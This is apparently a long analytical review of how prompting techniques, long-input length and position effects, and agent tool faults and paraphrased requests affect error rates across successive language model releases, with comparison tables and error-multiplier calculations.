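In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before every answer, and advised users against telling it to think step by step. OpenAI warned that this instruction and few-shot examples may not help and can sometimes hinder, in guidance reproduced in *Towards AI-Native Software Engineering (SE 3.0)* (2024). *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) found much the same for o1-mini on coding tasks. The model solved 93.9% of them with a plain prompt and 95.1% with AgentCoder, a technique that splits the work into writing and testing code. The paper counts this as a minimal improvement, though the error rate fell by a fifth, from 6.1% to 4.9%.

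Wharton School researchers reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 report on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompting. According to Ariel and colleagues' summary of the report, the technique helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to dedicated reasoning models.

Preet and colleagues tested step-by-step prompting on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models without reasoning switched on, it raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7%, which multiplied the error rate by 0.91. On four models with reasoning switched on, accuracy was 70.8% without the instruction and 70.7% with it. Four other ways of prompting for reasoning gave similar results, with gains of 3.9 to 4.7 points in the first group and no significant effect in the second. The two groups contain different models, so this is not a successor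 comparison, but the simplest explanation is that the prompt adds little when the model is already reasoning.

The same thing can happen with models whose reasoning mode is off. Ariel and colleagues told 29 models with public weights to give only the final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of the answers were still longer than 16 tokens, and most of those contained reasoning. Step-by-step prompting looks weak against such a baseline, which already includes part of its effect. Of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, 16 did nothing to prevent reasoning in the baseline answers.

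To force a direct answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. On competition maths, step-by-step prompting raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max by 16.0 percentage points over these forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked for no working. If a later version of a model reasons unprompted more often, the second kind of gain will shrink even if reasoning helps as much as before. An analyst whose users ask for short answers should still use the smaller figure, since it describes what those users will see.

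### Recent successors from Alibaba and OpenAI

The forced answers also allow a fairer comparison of recent Qwen models. The table shows each model's error rates with forced answers and with step-by-step prompting, both with the reasoning mode off. The first three models form one line of similar size and design, and the last two are close in size to each other.

| Model | GSM8K: error rates | Multiplier | MATH-500: error rates | Multiplier |
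|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62.7% → 4.8% | 0.08 | 68.0% → 12.7% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 59.0% → 3.7% | 0.06 | 57.8% → 8.0% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.5% → 3.3% | 0.06 | 49.8% → 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.7% → 5.9% | 0.10 | 63.9% → 11.1% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49.9% → 2.6% | 0.05 | 50.7% → 7.1% | 0.14 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, step-by-step prompting cut the error rate by 55 percentage points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50 for Qwen3.5 and 42 for Qwen3.6. The drop shrank because the later models made fewer errors without step-by-step prompting. Measured as the ratio of error rates with and without it, the effect was slightly stronger on every later model than on the Qwen3 model of similar size.

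The figures for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B need some caution. It answered about 51% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when Ariel and colleagues began its reply for it and 36% when they asked for a short answer, although it almost never wrote out its working in either case. Measured against the lower figure, step-by-step prompting would still raise accuracy by about 56 points, and the decline in that gain since Qwen3 would disappear.

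Preet and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 the same 4,348 multiple-choice questions. Requesting a medium reasoning budget instead of no reasoning cut the error rate from 43.8% to 27.0% on GPT-5 (a multiplier of 0.62) and from 38.8% to 26.1% on GPT-5.4 (0.67). GPT-5 still reasoned on 18% of the questions when no reasoning was requested, so the full effect on GPT-5 was probably larger, as was the decline in the effect between versions. Raising the budget from low to medium multiplied the error rate by 0.98 on both models. Switching reasoning on multiplied the error rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.93, so the effects on the two OpenAI versions were much closer to each other than to the effect on Claude.

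Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 on GSM8K and found that one technique lost its whole effect. The prompt called the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge. The table also includes an ordinary step-by-step prompt:

| Prompt | GPT-4o: errors in 100 | Multiplier | GPT-5: errors in 1,317 | Multiplier |
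|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12 | 1.0 | 79 | 1.0 |
| Step-by-step | 7 | 0.58 | 48 | 0.61 |
| Strict rules | 3 | 0.25 | 79 | 1.0 |

Khan thinks the rules stopped GPT-4o from adding its own assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, a lemonade seller charges $2 a cup on Monday and "the same price" on Tuesday. Under the rules, GPT-5 refused to answer because the phrase might have meant the same total revenue.

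The step-by-step multiplier barely changed, although the gain fell from 5 points to 2.4. This is weak evidence, because each model answered each question only once and GPT-4o's multipliers are based on a handful of errors. There is also some doubt about which model Khan tested, since the paper dates its GPT-5 snapshot ten months before the August 2025 version that Preet and colleagues used. Finally, Khan's baseline prompt contained only the question. When Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about showing working, almost every GSM8K answer was longer than 16 tokens, so Khan's baseline answers probably contained reasoning too.

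### Techniques that fade and techniques that last

These comparisons don't show a general trend towards smaller effects. Of the 12 multipliers calculated from Rudyk and colleagues' counts for the newer models, six are closer to 1 than on the older model and six are further away. Contrastive prompting had a slightly better multiplier on the newer model in all three pairs, but for GPT-4o that result depends on how tasks are scored. When a task counted as solved if any of the three answers passed, the technique's relative gain was smaller on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

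Asking for reasoning shows the clearest decline in value, and the decline depends on whether the successor already reasons. A team that moves from a model that answers directly to one that reasons by default should not carry over the old multiplier for the effect of step-by-step prompting. If the team then switches reasoning off to save money, the instruction may help again.

Few-shot prompting has no such simple pattern, partly because examples have several effects at once, and one is that they can discourage reasoning. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues put five questions with answers but no reasoning before the real one, and the share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%. Average accuracy was 5.7 points lower with the examples than with a request for a short answer. When they forced models to answer directly both with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The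 examples therefore hurt models that would otherwise have reasoned, but helped when reasoning was prevented. This may be why DeepSeek found that examples consistently made its reasoning model R1 worse. It could also have contributed to GPT-5.4's much higher error rate on contract clauses when the prompt included solved examples.

Examples also teach the answer format. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, five examples raised accuracy by 21.7 points when Ariel and colleagues accepted only answers in the requested format, but by 1.4 points when they accepted correct answers in any format. Examples therefore add little accuracy for a successor that already follows the format, even if its reasoning is no better.

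Some techniques may have had little effect even on older models. Penn Today reports that Wharton researchers tested expert personas, such as telling the model it is a tax expert, on six models with graduate-level questions. The personas gave no consistent gain and sometimes made the answers worse. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said that people first assumed personas would really help, "but it matters less today". However, a 2024 study in Ariel and colleagues' review had already found no significant effect in most cases across six models, so the lack of a consistent gain is not necessarily due to newer models.

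## Experiments on input length and position across models and releases

A user can drop a prompting technique that has stopped helping, but often can't make a contract any shorter. An analyst therefore still needs a figure for long input when the model changes. "Long input" usually mixes three conditions, and a model can respond differently to each:

- *Total length*: how many tokens the model receives.
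- *Position*: where in the input the relevant passage, or the question itself, appears.
- *Surrounding text*: what fills the rest of the input, such as blank space, unrelated prose or passages that resemble the relevant one.

If a customer adds 50 similar contracts to a prompt, all three change at once. A multiplier measured on that prompt may not apply to a single report of the same length, even on the same model.

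### The three conditions measured separately

The best-known result about position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), which found that models answering questions from several documents made less use of information in the middle of the input than at either end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that transformers have this bias before training starts. In one small Qwen model, the dip in the middle became relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps. If the argument is right, the position effect should keep the same direction as long as developers keep the architecture and don't train specifically against the bias. But the theory describes how strongly each token influences the output, and a model with this bias can still answer correctly.

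*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of input length by putting the facts at the start, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of blank space in between. On school maths problems, the effect differed in direction between two large models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 80.8%, multiplying its errors by 1.6, while Gemini 2.0's rose from 83.2% to 89.4%, multiplying its errors by 0.63. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, lost accuracy even when the researchers blocked all attention to the filler, so that only the distance between facts and question had changed. At 30,000 tokens, both lost accuracy on every task, by 8 to 50 percentage points.

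Surrounding text can matter more than length. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, asked six older models 198 graduate-level science questions after up to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. Casual chat lowered accuracy at 64,000 tokens by between 1 and 7 points. In another version, the conversation consisted of quiz questions about subjects such as law and history. The instructions for answering appeared either only at the top or again just before the science question:

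| Model | Accuracy with no earlier text | After 64,000 tokens, instructions only at top | After 64,000 tokens, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 20.5% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

Repeating the instructions removed most of the loss in every model, although the input was just as long. Gemini Flash's 12.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because many of its answers were in the wrong format. Model size did not predict the loss, since the smaller model lost more in the Gemini and GPT pairs and the larger one lost more in the Claude pair.

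*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares kinds of surrounding text at similar lengths. Records in the same format as the relevant one lowered accuracy by 11 points for a Claude model and by 3 points for GPT-4.1, though the GPT-4.1 drop was not statistically significant. However, in related runs with inputs of about 20,000 tokens, over a third of the calls to Claude failed, and the accuracy figures exclude failed calls.

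The effect of input length also depends on the task. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) lengthened inputs from 256 to 2,048 tokens with irrelevant passages. On questions that combine facts from several documents, this multiplied errors by 1.6 for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 for GPT-4.1 mini. On questions about a single passage, the multipliers were 1.2 and 1.1. Either model's multiplier would have been a fair estimate for the other model on the same task, but a poor estimate for the same model on the other task.

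### Model rankings and the shape of the decline

Besides fabrication, Roig's 172-billion-token document study measured accuracy on questions that asked for a fact from one document, or for a count, total or comparison across many. Overall accuracy on these questions was lower at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 in 25 of the 26 models tested at both lengths. The median loss was 10.4 points, with a range from 3.2 for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, rose from 24.8% to 28.6%, which Roig attributes to noise. Fabrication fell with length in seven of the 26 models, so the direction of the length effect was much more stable across models for errors in general than for fabrication.

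Its size was less stable. These are the overall error rates for models and their successors:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Loss in points | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 2.6% | 12.6% | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| GLM 4.6 | 6.7% | 14.2% | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 13.6% | 16.8% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.0% | 31.4% | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.5% | 9.6% | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.8% | 10.7% | 6.0 | 2.3 |
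| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.0% | 14.4% | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.2% | 57.9% | 27.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4% | 61.6% | 28.3 | 1.8 |

Only the Llama pair kept nearly the same effect on both scales. Across the two GLM updates, the multiplier fell from 4.8 to 1.2, mostly because the newer versions made more mistakes on short inputs.

Part of these losses comes from a change in the task. Longer inputs in Roig's study contain more documents, so a question about all of them requires more work. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93% of these cross-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 61% at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, it still answered 82% of the single-document questions correctly. The overall figures would therefore overestimate the error rate for users who look up single facts.

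A customer choosing between models may only need to know which makes fewer errors. In Roig's results, the models ranked almost the same at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would be an identical order). Among the 11 models also tested at 200,000 tokens, the correlation between the rankings at 128,000 and 200,000 was only 0.45, mainly because GLM 4.6 fell from second place to last and GLM 4.7 from third to seventh.

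Across the three lengths, accuracy fell slightly and then sharply in both GLM versions, from 93% to 86% to 38% for GLM 4.6 and from 86% to 83% to 57% for GLM 4.7. Qwen3 Next declined steadily, from 94% to 88% to 83%. A test that stopped at 128,000 tokens would have suggested that all three models handle long documents well.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, extended the range to a million tokens. They also tested 26 models, including closed ones, on seven kinds of task at up to eight lengths, starting at 8,000 tokens and doubling each time. One overall score summarises the curve from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and another the whole curve up to a million. The relative drop from the first score to the second averaged 24.3%. It was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest, at 60.5%, for GLM-4.7 with reasoning off. The drop was smaller in the newer model in each of these families:

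| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to a million | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.0 | 62.6 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.3 | 47.1 | 26.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.4 | 50.5 | 21.7% |
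| GLM-5 | 64.3 | 44.3 | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 46.4 | 27.5% |

The three GPT models score almost the same on the shorter range but nearly 10 points apart on the longer one, so a test on only short and medium inputs would not have shown the improvement. The improvement from GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 is less certain. The score up to a million tokens rose by 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 4.1.

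These percentages understate the effect of length, because a third of each overall score comes from tasks whose length does not vary. On the retrieval, aggregation and reasoning tasks alone, the drop was 33% for Opus 4.5 and 13% for Opus 4.6.

Some of the improvement may also come from higher input limits. When an input exceeds a model's limit, the test software removes the middle of the text. Opus 4.5 has a limit of 200,000 tokens, and its score fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000. A successor that accepts the whole input can score higher simply because it receives the text that was removed for Opus 4.5.

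GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gradually lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0 between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. It also dropped sharply beyond 128,000 tokens in Roig's study, at a length it supports, so truncation is unlikely to fully explain the decline.

The size of the decline also depends heavily on the task. When Huang and colleagues extended the range of input lengths to a million tokens, GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but it scored 98.0 on classifying items from examples in the prompt. GLM-5's score fell by 81% on question answering but did not fall on classification. A single multiplier for input length would therefore be wrong for most uses of either model.

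### Middle and end positions in older and newer releases

In the most detailed comparison of releases, *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied position, surrounding text and length separately. They put a school maths problem either at the end or in the middle of the input and filled the rest with other maths problems with worked solutions, the same kind of problems without answers, or ordinary prose. The inputs were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, and each combination had 50 questions. Most models solved more than 90% of the problems placed at the end, so that position serves as the baseline.

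The experiments first covered five models, then newer releases from four of the same vendors. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when the problem moved from the end to the middle of the input. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Older → newer model | Worked solutions, 64,000 tokens | Unanswered problems, 8,000 | Unanswered problems, 32,000 | Unanswered problems, 64,000 |
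|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash → MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 88 → 32 | 76 → 56 | 20 → 44 | 94 → 54 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX → GLM-5.1 | 34 → −2 | 26 → 36 | 30 → 40 | 48 → 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 → DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 → 4 | 14 → 32 | 14 → 16 | 22 → 18 |
| Kimi k2.5 → Kimi-K2.6 | 6 → −2 | 54 → 20 | 42 → 38 | 36 → 34 |

The change in middle-position loss between releases depended on the filler. With worked solutions, the middle position seems to hurt accuracy much less in the newer models. MiMo's loss shrank by 56 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 72), and GLM's disappeared. With unanswered problems, every newer model still lost accuracy at every length, and the loss grew in six of the 12 comparisons and shrank in the other six.

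Most of the changes with unanswered problems could be due to chance. After a correction for 12 comparisons, only the reductions for MiMo at 64,000 tokens and Kimi at 8,000 are clear. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek-V3.2 test at the longest length with a different random seed, the model's accuracy in the middle was 90% instead of 76%, a larger difference than several of those between releases.

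GLM's loss grew at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens only because its baseline, the accuracy on problems placed at the end, rose from 90% to 100%. Both versions solved 64% of the problems placed in the middle at 8,000 tokens and 60% at 32,000. GLM-5.1 made no errors at the end, so its multiplier is undefined at every length with this filler. The multiplier is also undefined for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at every length and for MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 8,000 tokens.

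The ranking of the two fillers was much more stable than the size of their effects. Across these eight models and three lengths, unanswered problems did more harm than worked solutions in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was MiMo-v2-Flash at 32,000 tokens, which lost 20 points with unanswered problems and 24 with worked solutions. An analyst could reasonably expect unanswered problems to be the worse filler for the next release as well.

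How the loss changed with length was less consistent. With worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12, 24 and 88 points at the three lengths and its successor lost 8, 16 and 32, so the loss grew with length in both. With unanswered problems, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 76, 20 and 94 points, so interpolating between the shortest and longest inputs would have badly overestimated the loss at 32,000 tokens.

In many of the errors, the model may have answered the wrong question. Across the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from similar questions could describe the effect better than position does. The results with ordinary prose as filler support this reading. Three of the first five models stayed within 2 points of their baseline at 64,000 tokens, although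 GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points and Qwen 2.5 7B lost about 30.

When a copy of the problem was added at the end and the original stayed in the middle, all nine models scored within 4 points of their baselines at 8,000 tokens. Without the copy, they had lost between 14 and 86 points. The copy helped less reliably at 64,000 tokens with worked solutions, where Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points below their baselines. Zhang and colleagues present the copy as a diagnostic test, not a practical fix, and did not try it on the newer releases at 64,000 tokens.

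An improvement on one task may also not extend to another. With worked solutions at 8,000 tokens, MiMo's loss between releases fell from 12 points to 8 on maths problems but rose from 6 to 22 on multiple-choice science questions.

### The Kimi multiplier

The Kimi results with unanswered problems illustrate how hard it is to estimate a multiplier from 50 questions. At 8,000 tokens, k2.5 got 3 of 50 problems wrong at the end and 30 in the middle, while k2.6 got 1 wrong at the end and 11 in the middle. The accuracy loss from end to middle fell from 54 to 20 points, but the error multiplier barely changed, from 10 to 11, because the error rate at the end also fell.

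The 34-point improvement is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 53 points. The multipliers are far less certain, with intervals of 3.3 to 31 for k2.5 and 1.5 to 82 for K2.6. K2.6's multiplier could be anything from a ninth of k2.5's to 11 times as large. If K2.6 had made two errors at the end instead of one, its multiplier would have been 5.5.

The longer inputs give a different picture:

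| Length | k2.5: errors in 50, end → middle | Multiplier | K2.6: errors in 50, end → middle | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 3 → 30 | 10 | 1 → 11 | 11 |
| 32,000 tokens | 2 → 23 | 11.5 | 1 → 20 | 20 |
| 64,000 tokens | 2 → 20 | 10 | 1 → 18 | 18 |

At 8,000 tokens, applying k2.5's multiplier to K2.6's baseline of 2% predicts an error rate of 20% in the middle, close to the observed 22%, while adding k2.5's loss of 54 points predicts 56%. At 64,000 tokens, the multiplier again predicts 20% and adding k2.5's loss predicts 38%, against an observed rate of 36%. Adding the loss was more accurate than the multiplier at two of the three lengths, even though the models and filler were the same throughout. An analyst who had seen only the 8,000-token results would probably have chosen the wrong method for long inputs.

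Much of the uncertainty comes from K2.6's single error at the end. At these error rates, measuring the change in the multiplier at 8,000 tokens to within a factor of 1.5 would take about 1,600 questions per condition.

### Other differences between the releases

Zhang and colleagues compared each vendor's newer flagship with the model they had tested first, so more than the version changed. MiMo went from a Flash model to a Pro model, and GLM from FlashX to the full GLM-5.1. Flash models are usually smaller and cheaper. Losses with worked solutions as filler fell sharply only for these two vendors, and the improvement may come from the larger models rather than the newer training. The earlier DeepSeek and Kimi models had lost little with that filler. Three of the newer models also use sparse attention, in which each token draws on only part of the input.

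Reasoning settings are another possible cause. The newer models ran on their vendors' defaults, with reasoning on for DeepSeek, MiMo and Kimi and off for GLM-5.1. Reasoning therefore can't explain why GLM-5.1 lost nothing with worked solutions, and it didn't protect the other three models from unanswered problems.

Huang and colleagues found that the performance of reasoning models generally declined less with input length than that of other models. They also tested three models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the relative drop was smaller for Kimi K2.5 (27% compared with 32%) but larger for GLM-5 (31% compared with 25%) and Qwen3.5-397B (23% compared with 20%). The general pattern may therefore exist partly because the reasoning models in the panel are newer and stronger.

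*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports how irrelevant text affected two successive OpenAI models at four reasoning levels. With reasoning off, the text lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 2.1 points and raised GPT-5.5's by 0.3. With reasoning on, neither model's average changed by more than 0.6 points. Turning reasoning on thus seems to have prevented a loss in GPT-5.4 that GPT-5.5 didn't have even with reasoning off. However, individual answers can change while the average stays steady, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

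### Length effects in models of late 2026

Studies from October 2026 still find losses on long inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of outputs. All three became less accurate as inputs grew and did worst when the key sentence was near the middle, though the inputs in that test were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had lost just 4 points in the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, so a good result with one kind of filler did not show that the position effect was gone.

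*GraphNIAH* (2026) finds less change at much greater lengths. From 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but Gemini's corresponds to an error-rate multiplier of 1.4, which could matter to an operator if it is real. Because the comparison starts at 200,000 tokens, it leaves out any loss at shorter lengths. The kind of filler had no clear effect on either model. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 72% with computer code as filler to 88% with essays, but no two fillers differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

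Length predicts accuracy less well across ordinary documents. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), the average accuracy of 18 models on each of 94 online discussion threads had a rank correlation of only −0.18 with the thread's length. The threads also differ in difficulty, so adding text to a given thread could still reduce accuracy.

The broadest of the new tests, *LEAPS* (2026), covers 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Accuracy fell significantly with length when models had to track a changing state or learn a pattern from observations. Post-trained models often did worse than their base models, so new post-training alone could change how well a model handles long inputs.

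## Experiments on tools and agent environments across models

An AI agent creates much of its own input. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, so a one-line request can grow into a very long prompt. Its tools and harness are working conditions too, and several of their features can vary:

- *Tool access*: whether the agent has a given tool, such as web search.
- *Number of tools*: how many tools the harness offers at once. Each one adds a description to the prompt and another chance to choose wrongly.
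- *Tool format*: how the harness describes the tools and how the model has to write its calls.
- *Tool faults*: timeouts, error messages and incomplete results.
- *Environment changes*: for example, a renamed database field or a new date format, with the same information behind it.
- *Choice of harness*: this usually changes several of the other features at once, along with the instructions and the rule for when to stop.

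### Faults, renamed fields and reworded requests

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. The researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. They ran each model under normal conditions and then under three others:

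- *Tool faults*: a program interrupts each call with a probability of 20%, usually with a timeout or a server error.
- *Altered interfaces*: field names, times and dates change format. For example, `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber` and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
- *Paraphrased instructions*: GPT-4o rewrites each request in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

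Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports each model's accuracy under each condition as a ratio to its baseline accuracy, averaged over two benchmarks. A ratio of 1 means no loss. The ratio for faults was at least 0.95 for 12 of the 15 models, and the ratio for interface changes was at least 0.90 for 13. The ratio for prompt changes ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The researchers conclude that models handle technical failures well but remain vulnerable to superficial changes in wording.

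Although 20% of calls were interrupted, the published code implies that the agent saw only about 2% fail. The program that interrupts a call also retries it up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults reach the agent. An operator whose search service is down for an hour can't infer much from a ratio near 1 measured with such rare faults. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, proposes testing agents at several levels of fault and perturbation, which would show how quickly each model gets worse as these increase.

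Some of the paraphrases may also change the task. In one example from the paper, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. On GAIA, the altered-interface condition changes the wording of the question as well as the tools' output, so it overlaps with the paraphrase condition.

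An earlier version of the harness failed on every GAIA task with an Excel file because of a missing import. It also left several ways for agents to find the answers, including copies of the benchmark online. The researchers fixed these problems for the final paper. Until then, the harness caused some errors that would have occurred with any model.

### Converting accuracy ratios into error multipliers

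The ratios resemble multipliers but measure accuracy instead of errors. The conversion requires the baseline accuracy:

error multiplier = (1 − accuracy ratio × baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

For a model with 80% accuracy, a ratio of 0.90 means that accuracy falls to 72% and errors rise from 20% to 28%, a multiplier of 1.4. The same ratio gives a multiplier of 1.07 at a baseline accuracy of 40% and 2.9 at 95%. The researchers found no systematic relationship between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA's tasks, but if the ratio is the same for easy and hard tasks, the error multiplier is larger on the easy ones.

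A low ratio can therefore occur with a small multiplier. GPT-5.2 had the lowest fault ratio on GAIA, 0.62, but its failure rate rose only from 66.8% without faults to about 79% with them, a multiplier of 1.2. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a much better prompt ratio on the same benchmark, 0.88, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to about 30%, a multiplier of 1.5.

The researchers also record every ratio above 1 as exactly 1. GPT-5.5's prompt ratio of 1.00 on τ-bench could therefore mean that paraphrasing had no effect or that it helped, so these ratios can't show whether an effect changed sign. The cap also makes an ineffective condition look slightly harmful, because it removes chance gains but keeps chance losses. For a model with 60% accuracy and 78 independent attempts per condition, the recorded ratio would average about 0.95 even if the condition did nothing. The true bias is probably smaller,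 since the same tasks appear in both conditions.

The next table converts the prompt ratios for three pairs of successive models into multipliers. Google's figures come from Princeton University's *Provider* page, and OpenAI's come from the *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last digit of each multiplier is approximate because most of the ratios are rounded.

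| Older → newer model | Benchmark | Baseline accuracy | Prompt ratio | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% → 80.8% | 0.83 → 0.92 | 1.24 → 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% → 79.2% | 0.69 → 0.88 | 1.27 → 1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% → 82.1% | 0.79 → 0.84 | 1.53 → 1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% → 76.2% | 0.82 → 0.86 | 1.20 → 1.45 |
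| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% → 79.5% | 0.87 → 1.00 | 1.19 → 1.00 or less |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 33.2% → 62.8% | 0.73 → 0.91 | 1.13 → 1.15 |

The accuracy ratio improved in all six comparisons, but the error multiplier rose in five of them. The newer models made fewer errors on paraphrased requests, but their errors on the original requests fell proportionally more. An analyst who took the higher accuracy ratios to mean that paraphrasing matters less, and so lowered the multiplier, would have made the estimate worse in most cases.

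Reusing an older model's figure unchanged would have predicted the newer model's error rate moderately well. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on GAIA with paraphrases, the older Flash model's multiplier predicts an error rate of 26% and its accuracy ratio predicts 45%. The observed rate was 30%. In five of the six comparisons, the observed rate lies between the two predictions, and in four of those five it is closer to the multiplier's. In the sixth, GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, the observed error rate was lower than both predictions.

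Two other entries in the tracker are probably Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, judging by how the paper describes their calibration. From 4.5 to 4.7, the prompt ratio on GAIA rose from 0.77 to 0.96, which cut the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.1. On τ-bench, the ratio fell from about 0.91 to 0.84, and the multiplier rose from about 1.4 to 1.9. The update therefore seems to have made the model less sensitive to wording on GAIA and more sensitive on τ-bench, although with only 26 tasks the τ-bench change could easily be due to chance.

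Whether altered interfaces affected GPT-5.5 more than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench depends on the scale used. The results are consistent with 78 attempts per condition, or three runs of each task, though the paper describes five. With altered interfaces, successes fell by five for both models, from 47 to 42 for GPT-5.2 and from 62 to 57 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 kept a slightly larger share of its original accuracy (0.92 versus 0.89), but its error rate rose by a larger factor (1.31 versus 1.16).

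Even for a single model, the ratios depend on the set of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a fault ratio of 0.78 on the 26 checked τ-bench tasks, the lowest of Google's four models, but 1.00 on all 50 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt ratio was 0.79 on the 26 tasks and 0.92 on the 50. On the 26 tasks, Gemini Flash's fault effect seemed to disappear in the newer release, with the ratio rising from 0.78 to 1.00. This is weak evidence that the newer model handles faults better, because the differences between task sets are as large as many of the changes between releases.

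### Adding tools

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that giving an agent a search assistant called WarpGrep, with everything else unchanged, raised scores on the SWE-bench Pro programming tasks by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. This effect is unusually uniform. At a baseline accuracy of 45%, it would multiply the error rate by 0.96.

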